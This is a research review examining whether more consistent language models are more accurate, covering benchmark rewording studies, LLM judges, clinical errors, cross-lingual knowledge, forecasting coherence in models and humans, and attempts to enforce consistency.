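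## Are more consistent models better at answering questions?

Results differ on whether models that are more consistent at question answering are more or less accurate. In a single set of tests, Lunardi and colleagues found a Pearson correlation between consistency and accuracy of −0.51 for language models with up to 15 billion parameters and 0.79 for larger ones. The negative correlation probably comes mostly from a few models that gave the same answer whatever the question was.

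### Models that always pick the same option

Lunardi and colleagues measured how often each of 34 models picked the same option for all six wordings of a multiple-choice question. Their plot has 204 points, one for each model on each of six benchmarks. About 150 belong to 25 smaller models and 54 to nine larger ones, counting GPT-4o mini as large, although OpenAI hasn't published its size.

A weak model that always picks option 1 is 100% consistent, because rewording a question can't change its answer, but it is right only about a quarter of the time. Six of the smaller models seem to have behaved like this. They came from five developers, yet their scores on each benchmark were almost identical, such as 23% on MMLU and 27% on OpenBookQA. On RACE, a reading test, they all scored 22% or 23%. Random guessing would have scored almost exactly 25%, because the test has nearly 12,000 questions.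 The scores make sense if all six models kept choosing the same option, which was right for 22% of the RACE questions. The prompt may have encouraged this by using "1" as its example reply.

This explanation is an inference from the published scores. But Lunardi and colleagues report that a few models were close to 100% consistent, and they couldn't explain why the most "stubborn" models were also wrong more often.

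Six such models can reverse a correlation. Suppose that among the other 19 smaller models, consistency rose linearly with accuracy, from 62% for the least accurate model to 82% for the most accurate, giving a correlation of 1. Adding six models with 100% consistency and 24% accuracy would lower it to about −0.42. The reported −0.51 is therefore weak evidence of how consistency relates to accuracy among small models that base their answers on the question. An evaluator could identify the others without knowing the right answers by shuffling the options between wordings, but Lunardi and colleagues kept the options in the same order.

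Pooling the benchmarks also affects the positive correlation. The larger models' average accuracy varied by 15 points, from 72% to 87%, while Mistral Large alone scored 20 points higher on SciQ, a science test, than on RACE (94% versus 74%). Models were also least consistent on RACE. Some of the 0.79 correlation therefore reflects differences between benchmarks, which could produce a positive correlation even if all nine models were equally good. Each model's six data points aren't independent, so the evidence is closer to nine observations than to 54.

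### Repeated questions and medical questions

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) avoided pooling in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* by reporting each model's results on a single benchmark of general knowledge. They asked every question ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of its answers matched. Their figures for the lowest temperature give a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between consistency and accuracy across 11 models. This excludes a twelfth model whose results exactly duplicate another's, apparently by mistake.

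Much of the correlation comes from the gap between three larger models, which were consistent on at least 96% of questions, and eight small ones, which were consistent on 24% to 79%. Among the eight small models alone, the correlation is 0.76. Among the three larger models, accuracy fell as consistency rose, from Qwen 2.5 (96% consistent, 83% accurate) to Mixtral (99% consistent, 70% accurate).

In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) found that consistency and accuracy were "largely independent" across five small models and three sets of 200 medical questions, with each question phrased five ways. Of the four models trained to follow instructions, Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent but the least accurate. On average, 85% to 89% of its answers to a question matched its most common answer, but that answer was right only 33%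 to 44% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.2 was less consistent, at 77% to 81%, but right 49% to 65% of the time.

The fifth model, Meditron-7B, was trained on a lot of medical text but not to follow instructions. On one set, 99% of its replies contained no valid answer. Hariprasad included such replies when scoring consistency, so a model could get a nearly perfect consistency score by failing in the same way every time.

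### Consistency as a judge

The highest correlation comes from a test in which models judged other models' answers. In *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025) tested 24 judges and found a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between a judge's consistency and its own Elo rating.

Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A player rated 100 points higher than an opponent is expected to win about 64% of the time. A language model "wins" when a person prefers its answer to another model's. The ratings in this study came from Chatbot Arena, a website that collects these preferences.

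The researchers took 2,800 existing pairs of answers, covering 140 pairings of models with 20 contests each. A judge read the question and both answers, wrote a paragraph of reasoning and then picked a winner or declared a tie. If *p* is the share of contests that a judge awarded to one model in a pairing, with ties counting as half, the judge's consistency score is

$$1 - 4 \times \text{average of } p(1-p).$$

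A judge that splits every pairing evenly scores 0, and one that always picks the same model in each pairing scores 1. The most consistent judge, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 0.257, roughly what a judge gets for splitting every pairing 15 to 5.

This score probably works because weak judges make more random choices. Suppose one model gives the better answer in 80% of contests. A perfect judge would score 0.36, while a judge who guessed half the time would pick the better model 65% of the time and score 0.09. Weaker judges also tended to favour whichever answer came first. The researchers used each order equally often, so a judge who always picked the first answer would score zero.

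The example also shows that this measure differs from other consistency scores. Each contest has a different question, so even a perfect judge should sometimes pick the model that usually loses. A judge who simply preferred longer answers could score higher than a perfect judge if one model in each pairing nearly always wrote the longer answer.

Elo ratings measure which answers people prefer, not whether those answers are correct. Voters may not know the right answer, and they may prefer a clear, confident answer that is wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues themselves call the ratings subjective. Even a correlation of 0.91 between judge consistency and Elo leaves a lot of uncertainty about accuracy. If Elo had a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy, the correlation between judge consistency and accuracy could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.98.

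The score also did not rank the best models accurately. Among the ten judges with the highest Elo ratings, the correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.74 in the lower group and 0.76 in the middle group. Llama 3.1 405B was sixth by Elo, and the model with the highest Elo rating was fifth by consistency.

### More consistent and more prone to clinical mistakes?

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that more consistent models made more mistakes. They measured whether a model applies a concept the same way when producing something as when checking it. For example, they asked a model to write an example of a concept, then asked it in a separate prompt whether that text was a valid example. There are 12 such tests, with scores adjusted so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

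They compared these scores with how often each model reproduced 215 medical mistakes that clinicians confirmed. In one case, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness and suspected anxiety. The model agreed that it looked like anxiety and recommended emergency care only if certain warning signs appeared, but the patient needed urgent safety advice.

The analysis covers 440 combinations of a model and a medical concept, such as seizures or high blood pressure. With 49 concepts, that implies about nine models. For each combination, the researchers estimated

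$$\log\frac{Y}{1-Y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 C,$$

where *Y* is the expected share of mistakes reproduced, *A* is accuracy on questions from a medical exam and *C* is consistency. The estimate of β₂ was 1.116. The standard deviation of *C* was 0.21, so an increase of that size multiplies the odds of reproducing a mistake by about 1.26.

The strength of this evidence depends on what the analysis accounts for. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real link.

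| Version of the analysis | Estimate of β₂ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Allows results to be related within a concept | 1.116 | under 0.000001 |
| Also allows results to be related within a model | 1.116 | 0.036 |
| As above, without the test on incomplete reasoning | 0.617 | 0.236 |
| Compares concepts only within each model | 0.147 | 0.66 |

The second row is a better guide than the first because the link comes from differences between only about nine models. Even the second row's p-value may be too low, since the method tends to understate uncertainty with so few groups. The last row shows that a model wasn't noticeably more likely to make mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently. Accuracy on the medical exam averaged 90%, so controlling for it may have missed real differences in medical skill.

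Mancoridis and Hitzig don't establish a mechanism, but they suggest that the test on incomplete reasoning resembles a common clinical failure, in which a model gives broadly sensible advice but leaves out a safety warning. In the test, a model writes a right answer with an incomplete explanation, then judges whether the explanation is incomplete. But it passes by *recognising* the gap, which should make it less likely to leave out a warning.

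A different explanation fits the direction of the result better. A thorough model might give a full explanation even when asked for an incomplete one, and then correctly say that nothing is missing. The test would score this as inconsistent, even though the same thoroughness would help with patients.

A tendency to say "yes" could also contribute. In ten of the 12 tests, the consistent reply to the checking question is always "yes", so a model that approved everything would get full marks on those tests. The same model might too readily accept a patient's theory that chest tightness is just anxiety. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their score doesn't fully separate consistency from a habit of agreeing. Until someone separates the two, the study is weak evidence that consistency itself is linked to clinical mistakes.

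### An early result on common misconceptions

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, concluded that consistency and accuracy "do not appear to be correlated". They tested eight models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, that invite common misconceptions. But they published correlations for only one model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and these don't show whether more consistent models were more accurate.

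The scores for all eight models suggest that more consistent models tend to be less accurate. In the table, accuracy is a score for how closely a model's answers resemble reference answers, and consistency is the share of answer pairs that a paraphrase detector judged equivalent when the researchers reworded the question.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 49.0 | 2.1% |
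| OPT-125M | 48.3 | 4.1% |
| Llama 2-13B | 46.9 | 20.7% |
| OPT-1.3B | 44.5 | 22.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | 43.9 | 53.9% |
| StableVicuna-13B | 43.1 | 38.5% |
| OPT-6.7B | 42.6 | 24.4% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 38.0 | 43.6% |

The Spearman correlation is −0.83, or −0.67 with the study's other accuracy measure. When the researchers repeated the original question at different temperatures instead of rewording it, the correlations were −0.31 and −0.12.

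These figures probably reflect a poor measure of accuracy more than any harm from consistency. The two smallest models scored as the most accurate, even though they could barely answer questions. A false answer can still resemble the reference answer. For example, "the seeds grow in your stomach" shares most of its words with "the seeds pass through your stomach". The choice of questions also matters, because larger models may learn popular misconceptions better than small ones do and then repeat them consistently.

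### The same question in different languages

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, asked models about the same facts in 17 languages. They had each model rank about ten possible answers in each language and compared the rankings, giving about 63% of the weight to whether the top answers matched. If a model ranks Beijing first and Shanghai second in English, but swaps them in Greek and leaves the rest unchanged, it scores about 0.37 on that question. Matching answers count as consistent even if they are wrong.

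Across four sizes of the BLOOM model, from 560 million to 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 21% to 26%, while consistency rose by only about two points. Qi and colleagues concluded that larger models get more facts right without being more consistent. But all four are versions of one model, and their accuracy was low and varied little.

Later studies found a clearer link between consistency and accuracy. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), consistency rose from 0.35 for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to 0.64 for one with 12 billion. *MuBench* (2025), which covers 61 languages, also found that more accurate models tended to be more consistent. GPT-4o was an exception on one test of reasoning about sentences, where it was less accurate than several open models but at least as consistent as some of them.

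A model can have similar accuracy in two languages and still answer some questions differently in each. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found no significant difference in accuracy between Persian and English for four models, but each model picked the same option in both languages on only 75% to 83% of questions.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the studies that allow a correlation across models. The figures for Pinhanez and Raj are calculated from their published scores.

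| Study | What changed between answers | Compared with | Points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues, smaller models | Wording | Accuracy | About 150, from 25 models | −0.51 |
| Lunardi and colleagues, larger models | Wording | Accuracy | About 54, from nine models | 0.79 |
| Pinhanez and colleagues | Nothing | Accuracy | 11 | 0.87 |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | The question being judged | Human preference | 24 | 0.91 |
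| Raj and colleagues | Wording | Similarity to reference answers | 8 | −0.83 and −0.67 |
| Raj and colleagues | Temperature | Similarity to reference answers | 8 | −0.31 and −0.12 |

No study changed one of these factors at a time, so any explanation of the disagreement is an inference. The range of ability probably matters most, because high accuracy forces a model to be consistent and low accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly in each of two wordings. At least one of its two answers is wrong on no more than 2(1 − *a*) of the questions, so both are right, and therefore agree, on at least

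$$1 - 2(1-a) = 2a - 1.$$

A model that answers each question twice, with 95% accuracy both times, must give matching answers to at least 90% of the questions. At 50% accuracy, its answers could never match, or they could always match because it repeats its errors. A study with many weak models can therefore find a positive or negative correlation between consistency and accuracy, depending on how those models fail. To separate the two effects when comparing methods, *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) proposes comparing consistency only between pairs of answers in the same category: both right, one right or both wrong.

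Training can also change consistency much more than accuracy. Pinhanez and colleagues found that the version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions was consistent on 79% of questions, compared with 53% for the base version, but its accuracy was only about five points higher. If a study includes both kinds of model, the differences in consistency between them partly reflect how developers trained them.

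Difficulty matters because consistent answers to hard questions are often wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models as agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent. But on the hardest tasks, approximate text matching marked the answer wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where a model behaved consistently. According to the paper, about 70% of those 52 were real errors. Consistency scores from a benchmark of such tasks could easily rank a model that repeats the same wrong answers above a more accurate one.

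## How much of the correlation is general ability, and how certain is it?

General ability must account for some of the correlation between consistency and accuracy, but nobody has measured how much. In the 2024 forecasting test, consistency predicted accuracy better than a general knowledge test did. That suggests consistency provides some information beyond general ability, but the samples are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

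### Why would consistent models be more accurate?

One reason for the correlation is that consistency violations are themselves errors, so the more consistent of two equally able models should be slightly more accurate. If a model's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 1.2, it provably loses 0.01 per question, about a sixth of the gap between the best and worst forecasters on the scraped questions in 2024.

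Random noise could also worsen both accuracy and consistency. Suppose a forecaster estimates each probability by imagining the future ten times and counting how often the event happens. If the true probability is 0.5, the noise adds 0.025 to the forecaster's expected Brier score. The sum of its probabilities for the event and its negation would also differ from 1 by a root mean square of about 0.22. With 100 imagined futures, these figures fall to 0.0025 and 0.07. Equally knowledgeable models with different amounts of noise would therefore still show a correlation, but averaging enough runs of each model would remove it. Averaging made little difference for the one model on which Andrews and Sarkar tried it.

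The third possibility is that a common cause produces both accuracy and consistency. A model trained with more computing power may know more about politics and also be better at working out what "A or B" implies, without either ability causing the other. In that case, the correlation would disappear among equally able models, and an evaluator would learn nothing from a consistency score that they couldn't learn from an ordinary benchmark. This explanation fits Fluri and colleagues' finding that chess engines matched for strength still differed severalfold in consistency.

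All three could be true at once. To separate them, researchers need to compare models of similar ability or adjust for ability statistically.

### Does consistency beat a general knowledge test?

Only Paleka and colleagues made a direct comparison, by also correlating their forecasters' Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Correlated with the Brier score | Scraped questions | News questions |
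|---|---|---|
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Average violation, arbitrage metric | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Average violation, frequentist metric | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Consistency did better in every case, by a small margin for the arbitrage metric (0.07 and 0.11) and a much larger one for the frequentist metric (0.30 and 0.28).

The comparison probably gives consistency an advantage over MMLU. The consistency scores came from the same forecasters whose accuracy was measured, answering forecasting questions with the same prompts, whereas the MMLU scores came from the "best approximation" of each forecaster and may not reflect whether a model wrote out its reasoning before forecasting. Each forecaster's Brier score on an earlier set of questions would be a stronger baseline.

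A partial correlation would show how much of the link remains after adjusting for MMLU. Let *C* be the average violation, *B* the Brier score and *M* the MMLU error rate. Then

$$r_{CB\cdot M} = \frac{r_{CB} - r_{CM}\,r_{BM}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CM}^2)(1-r_{BM}^2)}}.$$

Paleka and colleagues give two of the three correlations this needs. The missing one is *r*<sub>CM</sub>, between violations and MMLU errors. Even without it, we can work out a minimum. If MMLU explained the whole link, *r*<sub>CB</sub> would equal *r*<sub>CM</sub> times *r*<sub>BM</sub>, so it couldn't be larger than *r*<sub>BM</sub>. But 0.62 is larger than 0.55, so some of the link must remain. The value of *r*<sub>CM</sub> that leaves the least gives

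$$r_{CB\cdot M} \ge \sqrt{\frac{r_{CB}^2 - r_{BM}^2}{1-r_{BM}^2}}.$$

For the arbitrage metric, the minimum is 0.34 on the scraped questions and 0.33 on the news questions. For the frequentist metric, it is 0.78 and 0.58, respectively. This assumes that all the correlations cover the same forecasters.

These minimums don't rule out general ability as the cause of the whole correlation, because MMLU measures ability imperfectly. For example, ability alone could explain why the scores correlate if its correlation were 0.85 with consistency, 0.73 with forecasting accuracy and 0.75 with MMLU scores. Consistency and accuracy would then have a correlation of 0.62, and MMLU and accuracy one of 0.55, as they do on the scraped questions. Adjusting for MMLU would still leave a partial correlation of 0.42 between consistency and accuracy, even though consistency would explain nothing about accuracy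 that ability didn't.

Paleka and colleagues released their questions, forecasts and scores, so anyone who adds the MMLU results can calculate the missing correlation. Adjusting for the date of each model's training data would also be sensible, but the 15 forecasters use only nine different models. With nine independent data points and both adjustments, we could distinguish a partial correlation from zero only if it exceeded about 0.75. If we adjusted only for MMLU, we would need about 35 independent models to distinguish a partial correlation of 0.34 from zero.

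The released data also allow a comparison within the same model, since five models answered the scraped questions with both the basic prompt and the reasoning prompt. If the prompt that made a model more consistent also made it more accurate, differences in training couldn't be the reason. Five pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and a larger version would need new questions because newer models may have learned the 2024 outcomes.

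### How uncertain are the correlations?

A correlation from a dozen models can be far from the value that a much larger sample would give. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a way to approximate the uncertainty by converting the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

FutureSearch reported a correlation of 0.85 for nine agents. This gives *z* = 1.256, with a standard error of 1/√6, or 0.408. The 95% interval for *z* extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.456 to 2.056, which converts back to correlations of 0.43 to 0.97.

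| Study | Correlation | Models or forecasters | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues, scraped, arbitrage | 0.62 | 14 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| Paleka and colleagues, scraped, frequentist | 0.85 | 14 | 0.58 to 0.95 |
| Paleka and colleagues, news, arbitrage | 0.49 | 12 | −0.12 to 0.83 |
| Paleka and colleagues, news, frequentist | 0.66 | 12 | 0.14 to 0.89 |
| FutureSearch | 0.85 | 9 | 0.43 to 0.97 |
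| Andrews and Sarkar | 0.91 | 15 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| Hu and colleagues, chess | 0.94 | 6 | 0.56 to 0.99 |

The higher figures from 2026 are weak evidence that the link has become stronger, because the intervals overlap so much. One of the 2024 intervals includes zero. The interval for the MMLU correlation on the scraped questions is 0.03 to 0.84, which covers nearly all of the arbitrage metric's interval.

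Even these intervals are too narrow, because Fisher's method is meant for Pearson correlations and the last three rows of the table are rank correlations. A common correction for ranks widens FutureSearch's interval to between 0.31 and 0.98.

A bigger problem is that the formula treats every model as independent. Ten of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so a habit that happens to make one of them both coherent and accurate on stock questions will probably show up in the others. If there were only two developers, and each one's models were nearly identical, the points would form two clusters. The correlation would be close to 1 or −1 whatever the true relationship, because any two points lie on a straight line.

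The 15 models came from seven developers. If they carry only as much information as seven independent models, the interval around the correlation of 0.91 widens to 0.52–0.99. The correlation is still very likely positive, but it could be modest.

### Which coefficient, and which models?

Paleka and colleagues write in their introduction that some checks have a correlation above 0.9 with forecasting performance. The only coefficient that high is COND's 0.92, which is probably somewhat inflated by chance because it is the highest of 40.

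Suppose all ten checks had a true correlation of 0.6 with accuracy. With 14 forecasters and independent errors, the highest of the ten observed correlations would typically be about 0.82 by chance. COND's 0.92 is well above that, so COND is probably better than the average check, though 0.92 is likely an overestimate. Chance inflates the combined scores less because they use every check.

The choice of models can affect the correlation more than the choice of consistency check. If 14 models show no correlation between consistency and accuracy, adding one that is five standard deviations worse than average on both raises the Pearson correlation from zero to about 0.63. The Spearman correlation rises only to 0.19, because it uses ranks and ignores how far behind the last-place model is. This is a good reason to report both coefficients, and it supports Paleka and colleagues' decision to leave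 out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%.

A narrow range of models instead lowers the correlation. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of research on human forecasters, gives the example of a tournament that admits only people with an IQ above 140. It would probably find little correlation between IQ and accuracy, even if intelligence matters a lot in general. If the correlation is 0.85 across a wide range of models, the standard correction for restricted range gives about 0.63 among models whose consistency scores are half as spread out, and 0.37 among those with a quarter of the spread. An evaluator choosing between several leading models is usually comparing models with similar scores, so the published correlations are too optimistic for that purpose.

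Differences in training dates can raise or lower the correlation. If they accounted for a third of the variation in Brier scores and were unrelated to consistency, they would reduce a correlation of 0.85 to 0.69. But if the models with the newest data are also the most consistent for other reasons, the dates raise the correlation, as may have happened with Claude Opus 5 in FutureSearch's test. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing models with similar training dates.

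### Coherence and skill in human forecasters

Studies of people have larger samples, and most of the recent ones also find that coherent forecasters are more accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.68 between incoherence and error in a 2012 study by Tsai and Kirlik, who asked people to predict baseball results. In another study, forecasters took a separate test of coherence and predicted 11 events at five points in time. Their Brier scores, which are lower for more accurate forecasts, had a correlation of −0.50 with their scores on the 18-item version of the test and −0.39 with their scores on a nine-item version.

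The review reports 75 forecasters in one place and 175 in another, for what appears to be the same study. Even with 75, the interval for the correlation of −0.50 runs from −0.65 to −0.31, much narrower than the intervals for AI models.

For people, reasoning tests allow a comparison like the one with MMLU. The same research group found correlations with the Brier score of −0.34 for completing number series, and −0.28 for both a numeracy test and a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. The longer coherence test correlated more strongly than any of them. If the same people took both tests, the earlier formula gives a partial correlation for coherence of at least 0.39 in size after adjusting for number series. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, a combined measure of reasoning ability had a correlation of −0.27 among 409 people. Reasoning ability can't be compared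 with coherence there, because the tournament's website forced each forecaster's probabilities to add up to 100%.

Past accuracy was a better predictor than any of these. When Atanasov and Himmelstein split the questions answered by 515 tournament forecasters in half, the forecasters' accuracy on one half correlated at 0.74 with their accuracy on the other.

Earlier studies often found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, argue that those studies had too few participants. A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. The early studies' incoherence measures also let errors in opposite directions cancel out, while their accuracy scores added such errors together.

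*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment in which poker novices, occasional players and experts judged probabilities in the game. The more coherent groups were also more accurate, and so were the more coherent individuals. A model in which people estimate probabilities from a limited number of mental samples reproduced both this result and the earlier null results, which supports the noise explanation, at least for people.

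*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* used coherence to decide whose forecasts to trust. The study combined nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Giving more weight to the people who seemed more credible significantly improved accuracy.

Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, tested a similar method on 58 psychology students. For each of 60 topics, the students estimated the probability that each of four related statements was true, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the Moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Collins and colleagues reanalysed the data. They first adjusted each student's answers to make them coherent, so any further benefit from favouring coherent students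 couldn't come just from removing contradictions. Weighting by coherence still reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with weighting everyone equally. That figure is the best result from many combinations of formula, strength of weighting and group size, but nearly every combination helped.

Coherence seems to have helped mostly by showing which students knew about the particular topic, not which had more general ability. If it had helped by identifying the abler students, their average coherence on the other 59 topics should have worked at least as well as their coherence on the topic in question, because an average is less affected by luck. But that average helped only slightly when the students answered the related statements far apart, and hardly at all when they answered them together. A model-level score averages over every topic, so it loses this topic-specific information.

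Coherence predicted accuracy better in a second set of experiments, where 2,858 people had to use Bayes' rule to work out probabilities from given statistics. People who were coherent on one part of the task tended to be accurate on the other, probably because both parts required the same reasoning. However, four participants were coherent only because they answered 50% to everything. The strongest weighting sometimes gave their answers so much influence that large groups became less accurate.

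## Does making a model more consistent make it more accurate?

Making a model more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues built a system that cut the inconsistency of GPT-5.1's forecasts by more than 80% and improved their Brier score by 9.3%. But when they trained the same system without a penalty for inconsistency, the Brier score improved just as much. When other researchers rewarded models for giving consistent answers, accuracy often rose at first and then collapsed.

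The correlations between consistency and accuracy don't establish whether making a model more consistent makes it more accurate, because they mostly come from models that, as far as we know, nobody had trained to pass consistency checks. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. A well-informed forecaster's probabilities may add up to 1 because they all draw on the same knowledge, but a developer can also rescale a poor forecaster's probabilities to add up to 1 without adding any knowledge.

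Changing a model's consistency also helps to distinguish between causes of the correlation between consistency and accuracy. If consistency violations are themselves errors, removing them should improve accuracy slightly. If the correlation comes from noise, averaging several runs should improve both consistency and accuracy. If it comes from general ability, making a model more consistent without making it more capable should have little effect on accuracy.

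### Prompting GPT-4 to agree with itself

Fluri and colleagues tried to make two OpenAI models more consistent by changing only the prompt. They told each model to write down the opposite of the question, then answer both together. The model would then answer the same pair of questions whether it was asked about an event or its negation, so its answers should be more consistent.

The table shows the share of tests with a strong violation, meaning one above 0.2 on the researchers' scale.

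| | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |

Both models improved on negation and got worse on paraphrases. For GPT-4, the number of inconsistent sets of questions rose from 13 to 18 of 104 on paraphrases and from 30 to 35 of 51 on Bayes' rule, so either increase could be due to chance. But there is no sign that improving on negation made GPT-4 more consistent in general.

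A second prompt told the model to restate the question in a standard form and answer that version. It was meant to help with paraphrases, but strong violations rose from 12.5% to 14.4% for GPT-4 and from 30.8% to 37.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The models didn't always arrive at the same standard form, and Fluri and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions confused them. They couldn't measure the effect on accuracy, because the events hadn't happened yet.

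### Replacing forecasts with consistent ones

Paleka and colleagues changed the forecasts directly with a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which works in three steps:

1. It takes a question and writes the related questions needed for a check, such as the question's negation.
2. It asks the original model for a probability for each question.
3. It finds the consistent probabilities that a trader would use to make the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the one for the original question.

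If the model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the program returns about 0.45 for the event. For a question and its paraphrase, it returns a number between the model's two forecasts.

One round of this doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose the model forecasts 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program combines the first two forecasts into about 0.55 for the question and the last two into about 0.65 for the first paraphrase, so the question and its paraphrase still have forecasts 0.1 apart. The researchers therefore applied the program to its own output, up to four times.

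Using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and four nested rounds would take 49⁴, or almost six million. Paleka and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini, so they tested only NEGATION, PARAPHRASE, the two together, and EXPEVIDENCE. For EXPEVIDENCE, they made four adjustments in a row, each with a new related question, instead of nesting them.

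The table gives average violations on the arbitrage metric and Brier scores for the news questions after four rounds. Lower is better throughout.

| Adjusted to satisfy | NEGATION | PARAPHRASE | AND | COND | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| NEGATION | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
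| Both | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every version of the program improved on the checks it targeted. Adjusting for NEGATION reduced violations of that check by almost 90%, but it more than doubled violations of COND and made the forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the program doesn't reliably improve the forecasts' accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

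The loss of accuracy fits the earlier suggestion that the model tended to give low probabilities to both an event and its negation. If the model gives 0.1 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the program raises the event's probability to about 0.21. If the event then doesn't happen, as was probably common for the invented news events, the squared error rises from 0.01 to about 0.05.

The EXPEVIDENCE version did better than the general conclusion suggests. Its average violation fell on all ten checks, and its Brier score improved by about 6%. The researchers had expected this version to help most, because it makes the model consider whether other events would change its forecast. But accuracy improved almost as much with the PARAPHRASE version, which only averages forecasts for several wordings of one question. Running the original model several times might have had a similar effect, but the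 researchers didn't test that.

The results also show that Goodhart's law can apply to one check without making the others uninformative. The two versions adjusted for NEGATION scored best on that check but were the least accurate. The average over all ten checks still ranked the five versions in nearly the same order as the Brier score, with a Spearman correlation of 0.9. Most of the ten checks weren't used to adjust any version, so the average still contained information that the program hadn't targeted.

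### Teaching a model to reconcile forecasts

Yuan and colleagues trained a model to reconcile conflicting forecasts by reading the reasons behind them. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a set of related questions. The set included the question's negation, a chain of broader and narrower events (such as winning an election by at least 1% and by at least 5%) and, for about a quarter of the questions, a list of rival outcomes of which exactly one must happen. Sets averaged about seven questions.

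GPT-5.1 then searched the news and answered every question separately, giving its reasons. Finally, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, read all the questions, forecasts and reasons in the set and produced a new probability for each question.

The researchers trained the smaller model on forecasting questions with known outcomes. The training gave about equal weight to penalties for inaccurate forecasts on the original questions, consistency violations within each set, and large departures from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The last penalty makes it harder for the model to become consistent by giving answers that aren't real forecasts.

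They tested the system on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, after the release of both models. The Brier score improved from 0.1517 to 0.1375, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Violations fell by 89% for negated questions, 90% for rival outcomes and 83% for chains of events. Accuracy improved by 11% on questions from prediction markets and by 8% on questions drawn from sources such as economic statistics.

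### What made the forecasts more accurate?

The researchers also tested nine other ways of handling the same forecasts. The table ranks them by Brier score, along with the full method and GPT-5.1's original forecasts. The second column shows whether each method pushed the forecasts to satisfy the relations between different questions, and the last column combines violations on negated questions and rival outcomes.

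| Version | Pushed towards consistency? | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the consistency penalty | No | −9.7% | −52% |
| Full method | Yes | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained on ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | No | −8.9% | −58% |
| Average of ten runs | No | −6.6% | −42% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | No | −5.8% | −18% |
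| Nearest consistent forecasts | Yes | −2.8% | −100% |
| Trained without seeing the reasons | Yes | −2.7% | −82% |
| Forecasts moved towards the average for their set | No | −0.9% | −3% |
| GPT-5.1's original forecasts | No | 0% | 0% |
| Forecasts moved towards 0 or 1 | No | +1.7% | +28% |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy every relation | Yes | +4.0% | −100% |

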